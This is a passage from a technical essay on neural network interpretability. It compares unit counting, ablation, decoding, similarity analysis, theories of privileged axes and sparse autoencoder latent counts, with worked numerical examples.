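These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The scale runs to 1, but the highest index one could expect on this task is about 0.37. There are only two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time, and a network that falls from 87% to guessing loses 37 points. For the same reason, the indices for this task and for the 11-task networks are not directly comparable.

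Removing the remainder (last row) lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points. This suggests that neither subspace is enough for its task on its own, which makes it harder to describe the two as separate modules.

### Could the fitted map create the division?

A permutation has no continuous parameters to fit, while an invertible map on 256 units has 65,536. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check whether a map with that many parameters could split any network into any two parts.

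For the motion and colour task, they generated 100 random maps for each network, with the same amounts of stretching as the fitted map. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the fitted maps. Refitting the maps after shuffling the correct answers gave an index of 0.010. This second control is the better evidence, because I expect random maps to fail anyway, as a random subspace of a large layer is unlikely to isolate anything.

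Pairs of related tasks provide the most convincing control. In the 11-task networks, one pair involved comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, and another involved comparing two stimuli with and without a second set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, invertible maps reached an index of only about 0.05 for either pair in the softplus network and almost zero in the tanh network. The maps had as much freedom as before, but they could not separate tasks that share most of their computation.

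These controls answer the suspicion for the recurrent networks. But an invertible map is weaker evidence the more it is allowed to distort the space. The usual measure of distortion is the condition number, the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. Separating motion from colour in the two-unit example takes a condition number of 3. With a condition number of about 115, a map can separate two features whose directions are only one degree apart, and with 10,000 it can separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. Finding separate subspaces with a condition number of 10,000 therefore shows little more than that the directions are not identical. Saha and colleagues report condition numbers of around 10,000 in some settings for image networks, though they also found clear separation at much lower values.

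### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for content and style subspaces in image networks, and for syntax and meaning subspaces in language models. Their abstract says these functions dissociate under ablation, but the experiments tested retrieval rather than removing anything from the networks and measuring their behaviour.

For images, they repainted photographs in the styles of various artworks. They fitted the map so that pictures of the same scene would lie close together in one subspace and pictures in the same style would lie close together in the other. On new scenes and styles, they took each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, same-style neighbours were 16.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 when the map was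 a rotation and 1.1 when it was a permutation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.02. The three kinds of map ranked in the same order in most other architectures, but in ResNets the ratios stayed close to 1 with every kind.

In Pythia 410M, a small language model, permutations again did worst. Invertible maps did better than rotations for syntax, but the two did about equally well at retrieving sentences with the same meaning.

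Shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios down to about 1, so the separation was not an artifact of fitting the maps. But retrieval, like decoding, doesn't show that the network's own output depends on the subspace. Saha and colleagues propose testing this by removing the content subspace and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising objects but not at judging textures.

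### Decodable features that the network may not use

A decoder can succeed because of its own capacity to learn. Researchers who study language models check for this with control tasks, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019. The researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of decoder to predict it. If the decoder names parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also learns the arbitrary labels with 95% accuracy, most of its success may come from memorising words. The shuffled labels in the image experiments serve a similar purpose. Even when a control task shows that the information was in the layer, the network may not use it.

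Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Colour and texture therefore did not help predict the shape, but when a network was trained to name the shape, linear decoders could still identify both from its upper layers with above-chance accuracy. Both were harder to decode than before training, so they had been partly suppressed. In an untrained AlexNet, a decoder could identify the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer.

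They also trained small networks on two features that predicted the answer with different reliability. The easy feature was a linear function of the inputs, while the hard one required an exclusive-or. Decoders could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but could read the hard feature reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was using it. Decoding a feature is therefore better evidence that the network uses it when the feature takes several steps to compute, because a layer rarely encodes such features by accident.

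Even when a network needs some information, it may not need the direction a decoder reads it from. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found the single axis that best predicted each feature. Each axis accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in its feature. Removing either axis at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but removing the fitted motion subspace reduced motion accuracy to chance. The networks used information about motion, but enough of it lay in other directions for them to perform almost as well without the best axis.

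### When variance misstates a feature's role

Many population analyses treat the features that account for most of the variation in a layer as the most important. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this assumption with networks that had to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

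In the last layer before the output, both features play the same role, each determining one yes-or-no answer through a linear readout. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%.

To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations with and without each feature, then shifted the activations in either direction by multiples of this difference. Shifting along one feature's direction could flip every answer about that feature and none about the other, though for the hard feature this did not hold when the shift was extremely large. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a much smaller shift.

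A layer of two units shows how this can happen. Let *e* and *f* be the easy and hard features, each −1 or 1, and let the activations be 3*e* and *f*. The easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, but the output recovers both features perfectly by giving the second unit three times the weight. Flipping the easy answer takes a change of 6 in the activations, while flipping the hard one takes only 2.

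Rotating these two units by 45 degrees changes their activations to (3e + f)/√2 and (3e − f)/√2, and the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance of each. A researcher who labels each unit by its main feature will count two units for the easy feature and none for the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues found much the same pattern in the trained networks. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even the units that carried information about the hard one tended to respond more to the easy one.

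Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a hard feature can be computed in several ways, so some of the variance comes from intermediate results that don't match the feature itself. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to any pattern of the feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared.

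Researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features always dominate. In one set of image experiments, ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature, but ResNets favoured shape, the hardest.

### What similarity scores compare

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks, or a network and a brain, without matching their units. The researcher measures how different a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, puts the results in a matrix, and correlates it with the matrix from the other system. If the measure is Euclidean distance, rotating a layer's activations leaves its matrix unchanged, which is an advantage over counting selective units.

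But distances depend on variance. In the two-unit layer with activations 3e and f, inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, while those that differ only in the hard one are 2 apart. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks trained on the easy one alone. Lampinen and colleagues describe a case in which networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained only on easy tasks. Two networks can therefore get a high similarity score when they compute different things, or a low one when they compute the same thing.

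Scores that match individual units can be low even when two networks represent the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate the correlations between a network with one unit for each feature and a network that mixes *n* independent features equally in each unit. Even the best-matched units correlate at only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks that differed only in their initial weights. Almost no unit in one network mixed the features that both represented in a similar way to any unit in the other.

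### Four analyses of five small layers

The table below compares these methods side by side to show what they miss. Each layer has two units, and the features *a* and *b* are −1 or 1. The ablation column shows what happens to the network's output when a researcher removes the direction that carries *b*.

| Units | Output uses | Units for *b* alone | Decoding *b* | Distance if only *a* / only *b* differs | Ablating *b* |
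|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Both | 1 | Perfect | 2 / 2 | Harms output |
| The same, rotated by 45° | Both | 0 | Perfect | 2 / 2 | Harms output |
| 3a and b | Both | 1 | Perfect | 6 / 2 | Harms output |
| a and b | Only a | 1 | Perfect | 2 / 2 | No effect |
| a and a silent unit | Only a | 0 | Chance | 2 / 0 | No effect |

The unit count is zero both for the rotated layer, which carries all the information about *b* and uses it, and for the layer that carries none. Decoding distinguishes these two layers but gives the same result for the first four layers. Only ablation identifies the layer that carries *b* without using it.

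Ablation has the disadvantage that the researcher must first find the right subspace. The direction is known in these examples, but in a trained network finding it usually requires a decoder or a fitted map, and an axis that predicts a feature well can still be the wrong one to remove. Decoding can fail too. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is correct, but the patterns inside the computer look nothing like the quantities it is working with.

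### The neuron doctrine and the population doctrine

In 1972, Horace Barlow gave the classic statement of the single-neuron position, proposing that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of a very large number of high-level neurons. In his account, each neuron stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a single word describes, and faster firing indicates greater certainty that the pattern is present. His proposal doesn't require a dedicated cell for someone's grandmother, since several active cells can represent her together.

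The best argument for this position is that neurons, unlike directions in a population's activity, are physical parts of the brain. Each neuron has its own threshold and connections, and the cells it connects to receive its spikes, not coordinates a researcher has chosen. A population's activity also has infinitely many directions, so a researcher free to choose among them will find some that look meaningful.

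In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two styles of explanation in neuroscience. The view they call Sherringtonian explains cognition by the connections between particular neurons. The Hopfieldian view explains it by the spaces that populations of neurons form, and by how activity moves within them or changes from one to another. The same year, Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden defended the population doctrine, which holds that the population, rather than the neuron, is the basic unit of computation. Zhonghao He and colleagues trace representation engineering, which finds and edits concepts in language models as patterns across many units, to the Hopfieldian view.

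Another argument for population analysis comes from how neurons are wired. A receiving neuron responds to a weighted sum of inputs from many cells, and the weights define a direction in the population's activity. A cell can be essential to that sum even if researchers can't interpret its own responses.

The two 11-task networks show that neither position is right about every network. Counting and removing units works well in the softplus network and fails in the tanh network, although both perform the same tasks almost perfectly. The population doctrine is compatible with both results because a set of units is one kind of subspace, but this also makes it harder to refute. The claim that some subspace serves a task excludes very little unless the researcher limits in advance how large the subspace may be and how far the map may distort the space. The claim that particular units serve the task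 is easier to refute, and when an ablation supports it, we learn more about how the network works.

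## When single neurons or learned features are the right things to count

In Bau and colleagues' rotation test, a trained network's own axes matched nameable concepts far more often than random axes did. There are several theories of why training or evolution would favour some axes over others. If these theories are right, single units can be good evidence about how a network works, but it takes a further argument to show that the number of such units is also good evidence.

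### Why a nonlinearity makes some axes special

Suppose one network has two units with values *a* and *b*, and another has the rotated values (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Once both networks apply a ReLU to each unit, no linear map can convert one network's activations into the other's.

For example, when *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the first network's activations are (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1.5, 1). The middle point is halfway between the other two, and any linear map would keep it halfway. But the second rotated unit's activations are 0, 0 and 0.35, and 0 is not halfway between 0 and 0.35, so no linear map can produce them from the first network's activations. This happens because each ReLU bends a unit's response where its input crosses zero. The bends are at *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 in the first network and at *a* = *b* and *a* = −*b* in the second, and a linear map can't move them.

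In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a theorem about when units in two networks must match. Suppose a linear map plus a constant converts one network's values into the other's, both just before a nonlinearity and at the next layer. Then every unit whose nonlinearity the first network uses has a counterpart in the second, with the same value apart from rescaling. A network uses a ReLU unit's nonlinearity if the value entering the ReLU is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight.

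The theorem also gives a minimum share of matching units. If a layer has *d* units, and solving the task with that architecture takes at least *m* used units, then at least *m/d* of the units must have counterparts. For example, if a task requires at least 300 used units in a layer of 1,000, at least 30% of the layer's units must have a match. Harder tasks require more used units, so networks that solve them must share more axes. *m* would be difficult to find for a real task, because that requires knowing how well the best network of every size can do. Yamins and Nayebi also give approximate versions of the theorem, because real networks never match exactly.

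Axes that match across networks may not be meaningful, since two networks could share a unit that responds to a mixture of features nobody has a name for. An activation function that acts on each unit separately is also not enough to make each unit represent its own variable. Tanh acts this way, yet removing single units from Saha and colleagues' tanh network could not separate the tasks.

### How an energy cost can favour one variable per neuron

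Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that real neurons cannot have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy. Together, these constraints can mean that a network uses less energy when each neuron represents a single variable.

Let *x* and *y* be independent variables, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Two dedicated neurons could have activations *x* + 1 and *y* + 1, where adding 1 keeps them from going negative. If energy is the average squared activation, each neuron's energy is its variance plus its squared mean, or 1/3 + 1, and the total for both is 2.67.

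Two mixed neurons could encode (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 instead. These values go as low as −√2, so each neuron needs a baseline of √2 and uses 1/3 + 2 units of energy. Together they use 4.67 units, 75% more energy for the same information.

The mixed code requires more activity because *x* and *y* can both be extreme at once. Suppose instead that only one of them is nonzero at a time, so that (*x*, *y*) is always (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), each equally often. The dedicated neurons still need a baseline of 1, and their squared activity now averages 3 in total. The mixed neurons need a baseline of only 0.71, and their total averages 2. This change in which combinations occur now favors the mixed code and would reduce the count of pure neurons from two to zero, although both codes carry both variables perfectly.

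In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study a network that reconstructs linear mixtures of several sources. Its hidden activations can't be negative, and it minimises squared activations plus squared weights. They prove that each hidden neuron encodes at most one source if and only if the sources' values spread out enough to enclose a certain ellipse and touch its boundary only in particular directions. The ellipse depends on how the data mix the sources, so changing the mixture can change whether the optimal code has neurons dedicated to single sources or neurons that combine several, even if the sources stay the same.

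### When the optimal code fixes each neuron's tuning

A second theorem by Dorrell and colleagues gives conditions under which an optimal population can have only one set of tuning curves, even if its neurons don't each encode a single source.

A population can be described by the dot products between its responses to every pair of conditions. If there are more neurons than conditions, many coding problems are convex in these dot products, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Any two populations of the same size that have the best dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection. The remaining question is which rotations and reflections keep every activation nonnegative.

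If the responses are varied enough, only reorderings of the neurons do so. The theorem's condition again uses an ellipse, this time centred on the population's average response and just touching zero activity for each neuron. The smallest convex region containing all the responses must contain at least one such ellipse, and a technical condition limits where the two can touch. In the example of the dedicated neurons x + 1 and y + 1, the responses fill a square from 0 to 2 on each axis, and the average response is (1, 1). A circle of radius 1 centred there fits inside the square, so the tuning is fixed.

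Dorrell and colleagues show with two simulated place cells that overlapping fields can break the condition. A version with two places, A and B, is easy to check by hand. If the cells don't overlap, their activations might be (2, 0) at A and (0, 2) at B, and any rotation makes one of them negative. If the cells do overlap, a rotation of about 27 degrees can keep everything non-negative:

| | Place A | Place B |
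|---|---|---|
| Original cells | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Rotated cells | 2.24 and 0 | 1.79 and 1.34 |

Both populations use the same energy and have the same dot products, so an objective that depends only on these has the same value for both. But both original cells fire at A, while the second rotated cell fires only at B. A count of cells that fire in only one place would be zero for the original population and one for the rotated population.

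The same theory may explain why grid cells come in separate modules. Dorrell and colleagues took hypothetical cells from two modules and found that their tuning was fixed unless one lattice's frequency was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. When it was close, they could rotate the cells into mixtures without making any activation negative.

These results give good reason to study tuning curves, but they apply to optimal populations, and a trained network or a brain may not be optimal. Checking conditions of this kind is often computationally intractable for large populations. The second theorem's condition is sufficient, but Dorrell and colleagues only conjecture that it is also necessary, so tuning may be fixed in some populations that fail it.

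### Tuning as evidence of an algorithm

Whittington and Dorrell go further, arguing that if biological constraints limit both the algorithms a brain can use and the tuning of its neurons, then tuning can reveal which algorithm the brain is using.

Whittington and Dorrell's main example is Jarvis and colleagues' exclusive-or task with a gap between the two answers. The network's hidden layer uses two neurons that read the answer from the gap when the gap is large, and four neurons, one for each input, when it is small. Jarvis and colleagues attributed the switch to learning speed, and Whittington and Dorrell show that differences in the solutions' energy use also produce it. Under either explanation, anyone can tell which solution the network uses by looking at its neurons.

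The number of *different* tuning curves, two or four, is the useful count here. A wider network could have fifty copies of each, so a count of all selective neurons would mostly reflect its width. The example also has only two candidate algorithms, both known in advance, whereas in most of the brain a neuroscientist would have to think of the candidates first. Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as a long way from substantiated and say that much more work is needed on vision, where researchers often don't even know the task.

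They also cite place and grid cells, which serve different purposes but can look alike when researchers reduce each population's activity to a few dimensions. Single-cell tuning separates the two immediately. They concede that other population analyses would too, for example by testing how the cells change when the animal enters a new environment.

### Shared axes in brains and networks

If axes were arbitrary, we would not expect one person's individual neurons to match another's, even if their populations carried the same information. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, using several kinds of brain data and both image and sound networks. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained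 on the same kind of input. The shared axes also had practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks contain class-selective units even though they have no information about how important the classes are. This favors a general explanation of the brain's axes for faces and food, such as a nonlinearity or a need to limit energy use, over one based on how much faces and food matter to people.

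In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) show that many single neurons in the visual cortex of macaques can also be described in words. For each of 438 neurons in area V1 and 205 in V4, a language model wrote a short description based on the photographs predicted to activate the neuron most and least. An image generator then made new pictures from the description. In V4, these pictures drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs.

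The responses came from models fitted to the neurons, not from the animals, so the result depends on how well those models predict responses to generated pictures. Many descriptions of V4 neurons also combine form, colour and texture. A neuron for "green curved stripes" is easy to describe, but whether it counts as a colour neuron depends on the researcher's definition.

### From special axes to informative counts

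None of this shows that a larger number of neurons means a better representation. In fact, the squared costs in *Convex Efficient Coding* leave the number open. Suppose one neuron has activation *z* and output weight *w*, and we replace it with four neurons that each have activation z/2 and weight w/2. Then:

- the output is 4 × (z/2)(w/2) = wz, as before;
- the squared activations add up to 4 × z²/4 = z², as before;
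- the squared weights add up to 4 × w²/4 = w², as before.

If there are neurons to spare, equally good solutions can therefore use one, four or forty neurons for the same variable. The theorem about sources guarantees at least one neuron for each source but sets no upper limit. If energy use were proportional to total activity instead of its square, the four copies would use twice as much energy as the single neuron, and the best number would be smaller. But that number would then depend on how energy use scales with activity, and the output would still be the same.

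To interpret the number of units selective for a variable, researchers need to show that it varies with something else. They could train networks on tasks in which the variable matters to different degrees, or add different amounts of noise to the activations, and check whether the number changes too. If it rises only with noise, the extra units are probably backup copies.

### Counting sparse autoencoder latents

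In language models, researchers often count learned features instead of units. They usually take these features from the residual stream, a running total of activations that each layer takes as input and adds to. The residual stream's coordinates can be negative, and no ReLU is applied to each one separately, so the theories above give little reason to expect each coordinate to represent a single variable.

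A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of directions for describing these activations. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here *x* is the list of activations, *f* lists how active each learned feature, or latent, is, and x̂ is the reconstruction of *x*. The function σ, such as a ReLU, keeps *f* non-negative and mostly zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

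‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S(f) penalises having many active latents and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs add a further term to revive latents that never activate. The researcher chooses λ and the dictionary size, which is the number of latents.

Both choices affect how many latents respond to a concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but one latent responds to blue in the first and three do in the second.

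The penalty is lower for the second dictionary. Suppose the colour and shape directions are at right angles and S(f) is the sum of the latents' activations. If "blue" and "square" each have an activation of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" latent needs an activation of √2 along the combined direction, so its penalty is about 1.41λ.

A stronger penalty can also lower the count. If a concept appears along one latent's direction with strength *a*, and no other latent overlaps with it, that latent's best activation is *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If three such latents pick up French text at strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0.2, all three are active when λ is 0.1, two when it is 0.6, and one when it is 1.

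### Latents that are missing or made of parts

Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders can find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small with the same penalty. This table shows four of them.

| Dictionary size | Average number of active latents | Share of latents active | Reconstruction error |
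|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.7% | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.09% | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.04% | 1.14 |

The dictionary grows by a factor of 128, but the number of active latents rises by only about a quarter, so their share falls a hundredfold even though the language model does not change.

Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to find out what the extra latents do. Some reduced the error, which suggests that the smaller dictionary was missing something. Others increased it, because the smaller dictionary already had similar latents and was now adding the same information twice. The cosine similarity between the directions of the inserted and existing latents, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, predicted fairly well whether the error would fall or rise. Latents with a similarity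 below 0.7 tended to reduce it.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 when it was not. The language model might represent a concept even if a researcher found no latent for that concept in the smallest dictionary.

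Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

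This is convincing evidence that many latents in large dictionaries combine simpler ones. But the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may include something these parts leave out. The researchers also chose the number of meta-latents, 2,304, and there is no reason to think splitting should stop there. Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, which is sensible for many uses but makes it hard to interpret the number of latents for a concept as a fact about the model.

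### When the true features can be recovered

A feature is identifiable if every optimal solution recovers it, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that classifiers learn linear mixtures of the variables behind their data, and that sparse methods can then separate those variables. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves the conditions under which each step works.

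One analysis assumes that *n* hidden variables generate the inputs invertibly, and that the log-odds of the labels are linear in these variables. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in the variables that affect the labels. If a layer has at least n′ units, the part of its activations that the output uses is a linear function of the hidden variables in every optimal solution. If it has fewer, the best solution is generally nonlinear and distorts the variables.

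Single units recover single variables under stronger conditions. The layer must have as many units as there are variables, and all the variables must affect the labels. The variables must be non-negative and exponentially distributed within each class. The activations must also be non-negative and use as little energy as possible. In simulations, networks with ReLU outputs slowly converged on one variable per unit, as predicted, while those with linear outputs kept mixing them.

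Zhou and Klindt offer this as a possible explanation of grandmother cells. It is also the clearest case in which single units are the right things to count, but the count for each variable is always one, however well the network represents that variable. When there are more units than variables, the classification loss does not constrain the spare dimensions, and the theorem about single units no longer applies.

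The result for sparse features covers layers in which variables outnumber units. It requires that at most *k* variables are active at once and that no two such combinations produce the same activations. A layer with two units and three variables shows why this matters:

- h₁ = z₁ + z₃
- h₂ = z₂ + z₃

Activations of (1, 1) must mean z₃ = 1 if only one variable can be active at a time, but they could also mean z₁ = z₂ = 1 if two can be. If z₁ stands for "blue", z₂ for "square" and z₃ for "blue square", this is the ambiguity that Leask and colleagues describe. A sparse method will return "blue square" because it needs only one variable, whether or not the network treats it as one thing.

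Even when the conditions hold, an autoencoder has to learn the right directions. In simulations where only one variable was active at a time, the features found by unsupervised dictionary learning had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables, and the correlation fell notably when more variables were active. A decoder trained with the true variables as labels recovered them almost perfectly, so the information was available, and much of the error came from having to find the features without labels.

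Real data allow only an indirect test because nobody knows the true variables. Zhou and Klindt reasoned that if two networks recover the same variables, the units easiest to interpret in one should have the closest counterparts in the other. They found this tendency in every comparison of four image networks, and more weakly in three language models. In a comparison of two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that a true set of sparse variables may not exist.

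### Whether stability makes counts comparable

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two scores for a dictionary. Fidelity measures how well it reconstructs the activations. Stability measures whether its latents can be told apart. If μ is the largest overlap between any two directions and at most *K* latents are active at once, different combinations remain distinguishable when

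μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

With five active latents, the overlap must be below 0.11, and with fifty it must be below about 0.01. Real dictionaries rarely meet this condition for every latent and input, so the stability score is the highest quantile of overlap and sparsity at which the condition still holds.

Hu and colleagues compared five dictionary designs. In one of them, BiJumpReLU, each latent has learned thresholds for becoming active. For Gemma2-2B on Wikipedia text, BiJumpReLU's stability was 99.8 out of 100, compared with 39.3 for a design that always keeps the fifty most active latents. BiJumpReLU also had the highest average fidelity and stability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Across 40 combinations of model, dataset and design, more stable dictionaries tended to have latents with more consistent meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

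The stability score measures only whether latents within one dictionary are distinguishable. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether a second training run would find the same latents. In the example of colours and shapes, the six-latent dictionary has two active latents, so the limit on overlap is 1/3, and its directions don't overlap at all. In the nine-latent dictionary, "blue square" and "blue circle" overlap by 0.5, but only one latent is active, so the limit is 1. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with an adjusted inner product, which leads to the same conclusion here. Both dictionaries have perfect fidelity and stability, but the nine-latent dictionary has three times as many latents for blue.

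A concept's breadth also affects the count. Hu and colleagues matched latents to the basic units of meaning in HowNet, an expert-made database of concepts. A single latent was enough for only about 1% of them, and most needed more than six, drawn from several layers. Units of meaning that covered more words tended to need more latents. If a researcher finds twenty latents for "animal" and two for "violin", the difference may mainly reflect that there are more kinds of animal than of violin.

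None of these measures makes the number of latents comparable between language models. Using the same dictionary size for both is not enough, because the autoencoder for a model with more features may have to fit them into broader latents. Researchers could train several autoencoders on each model, with different sizes, penalties and random seeds, and count the latents for the concept in each. If one model has more at every setting, the result at least doesn't depend on those choices. If the model with more latents changes with dictionary size, the difference at any one size is weak evidence about the models.
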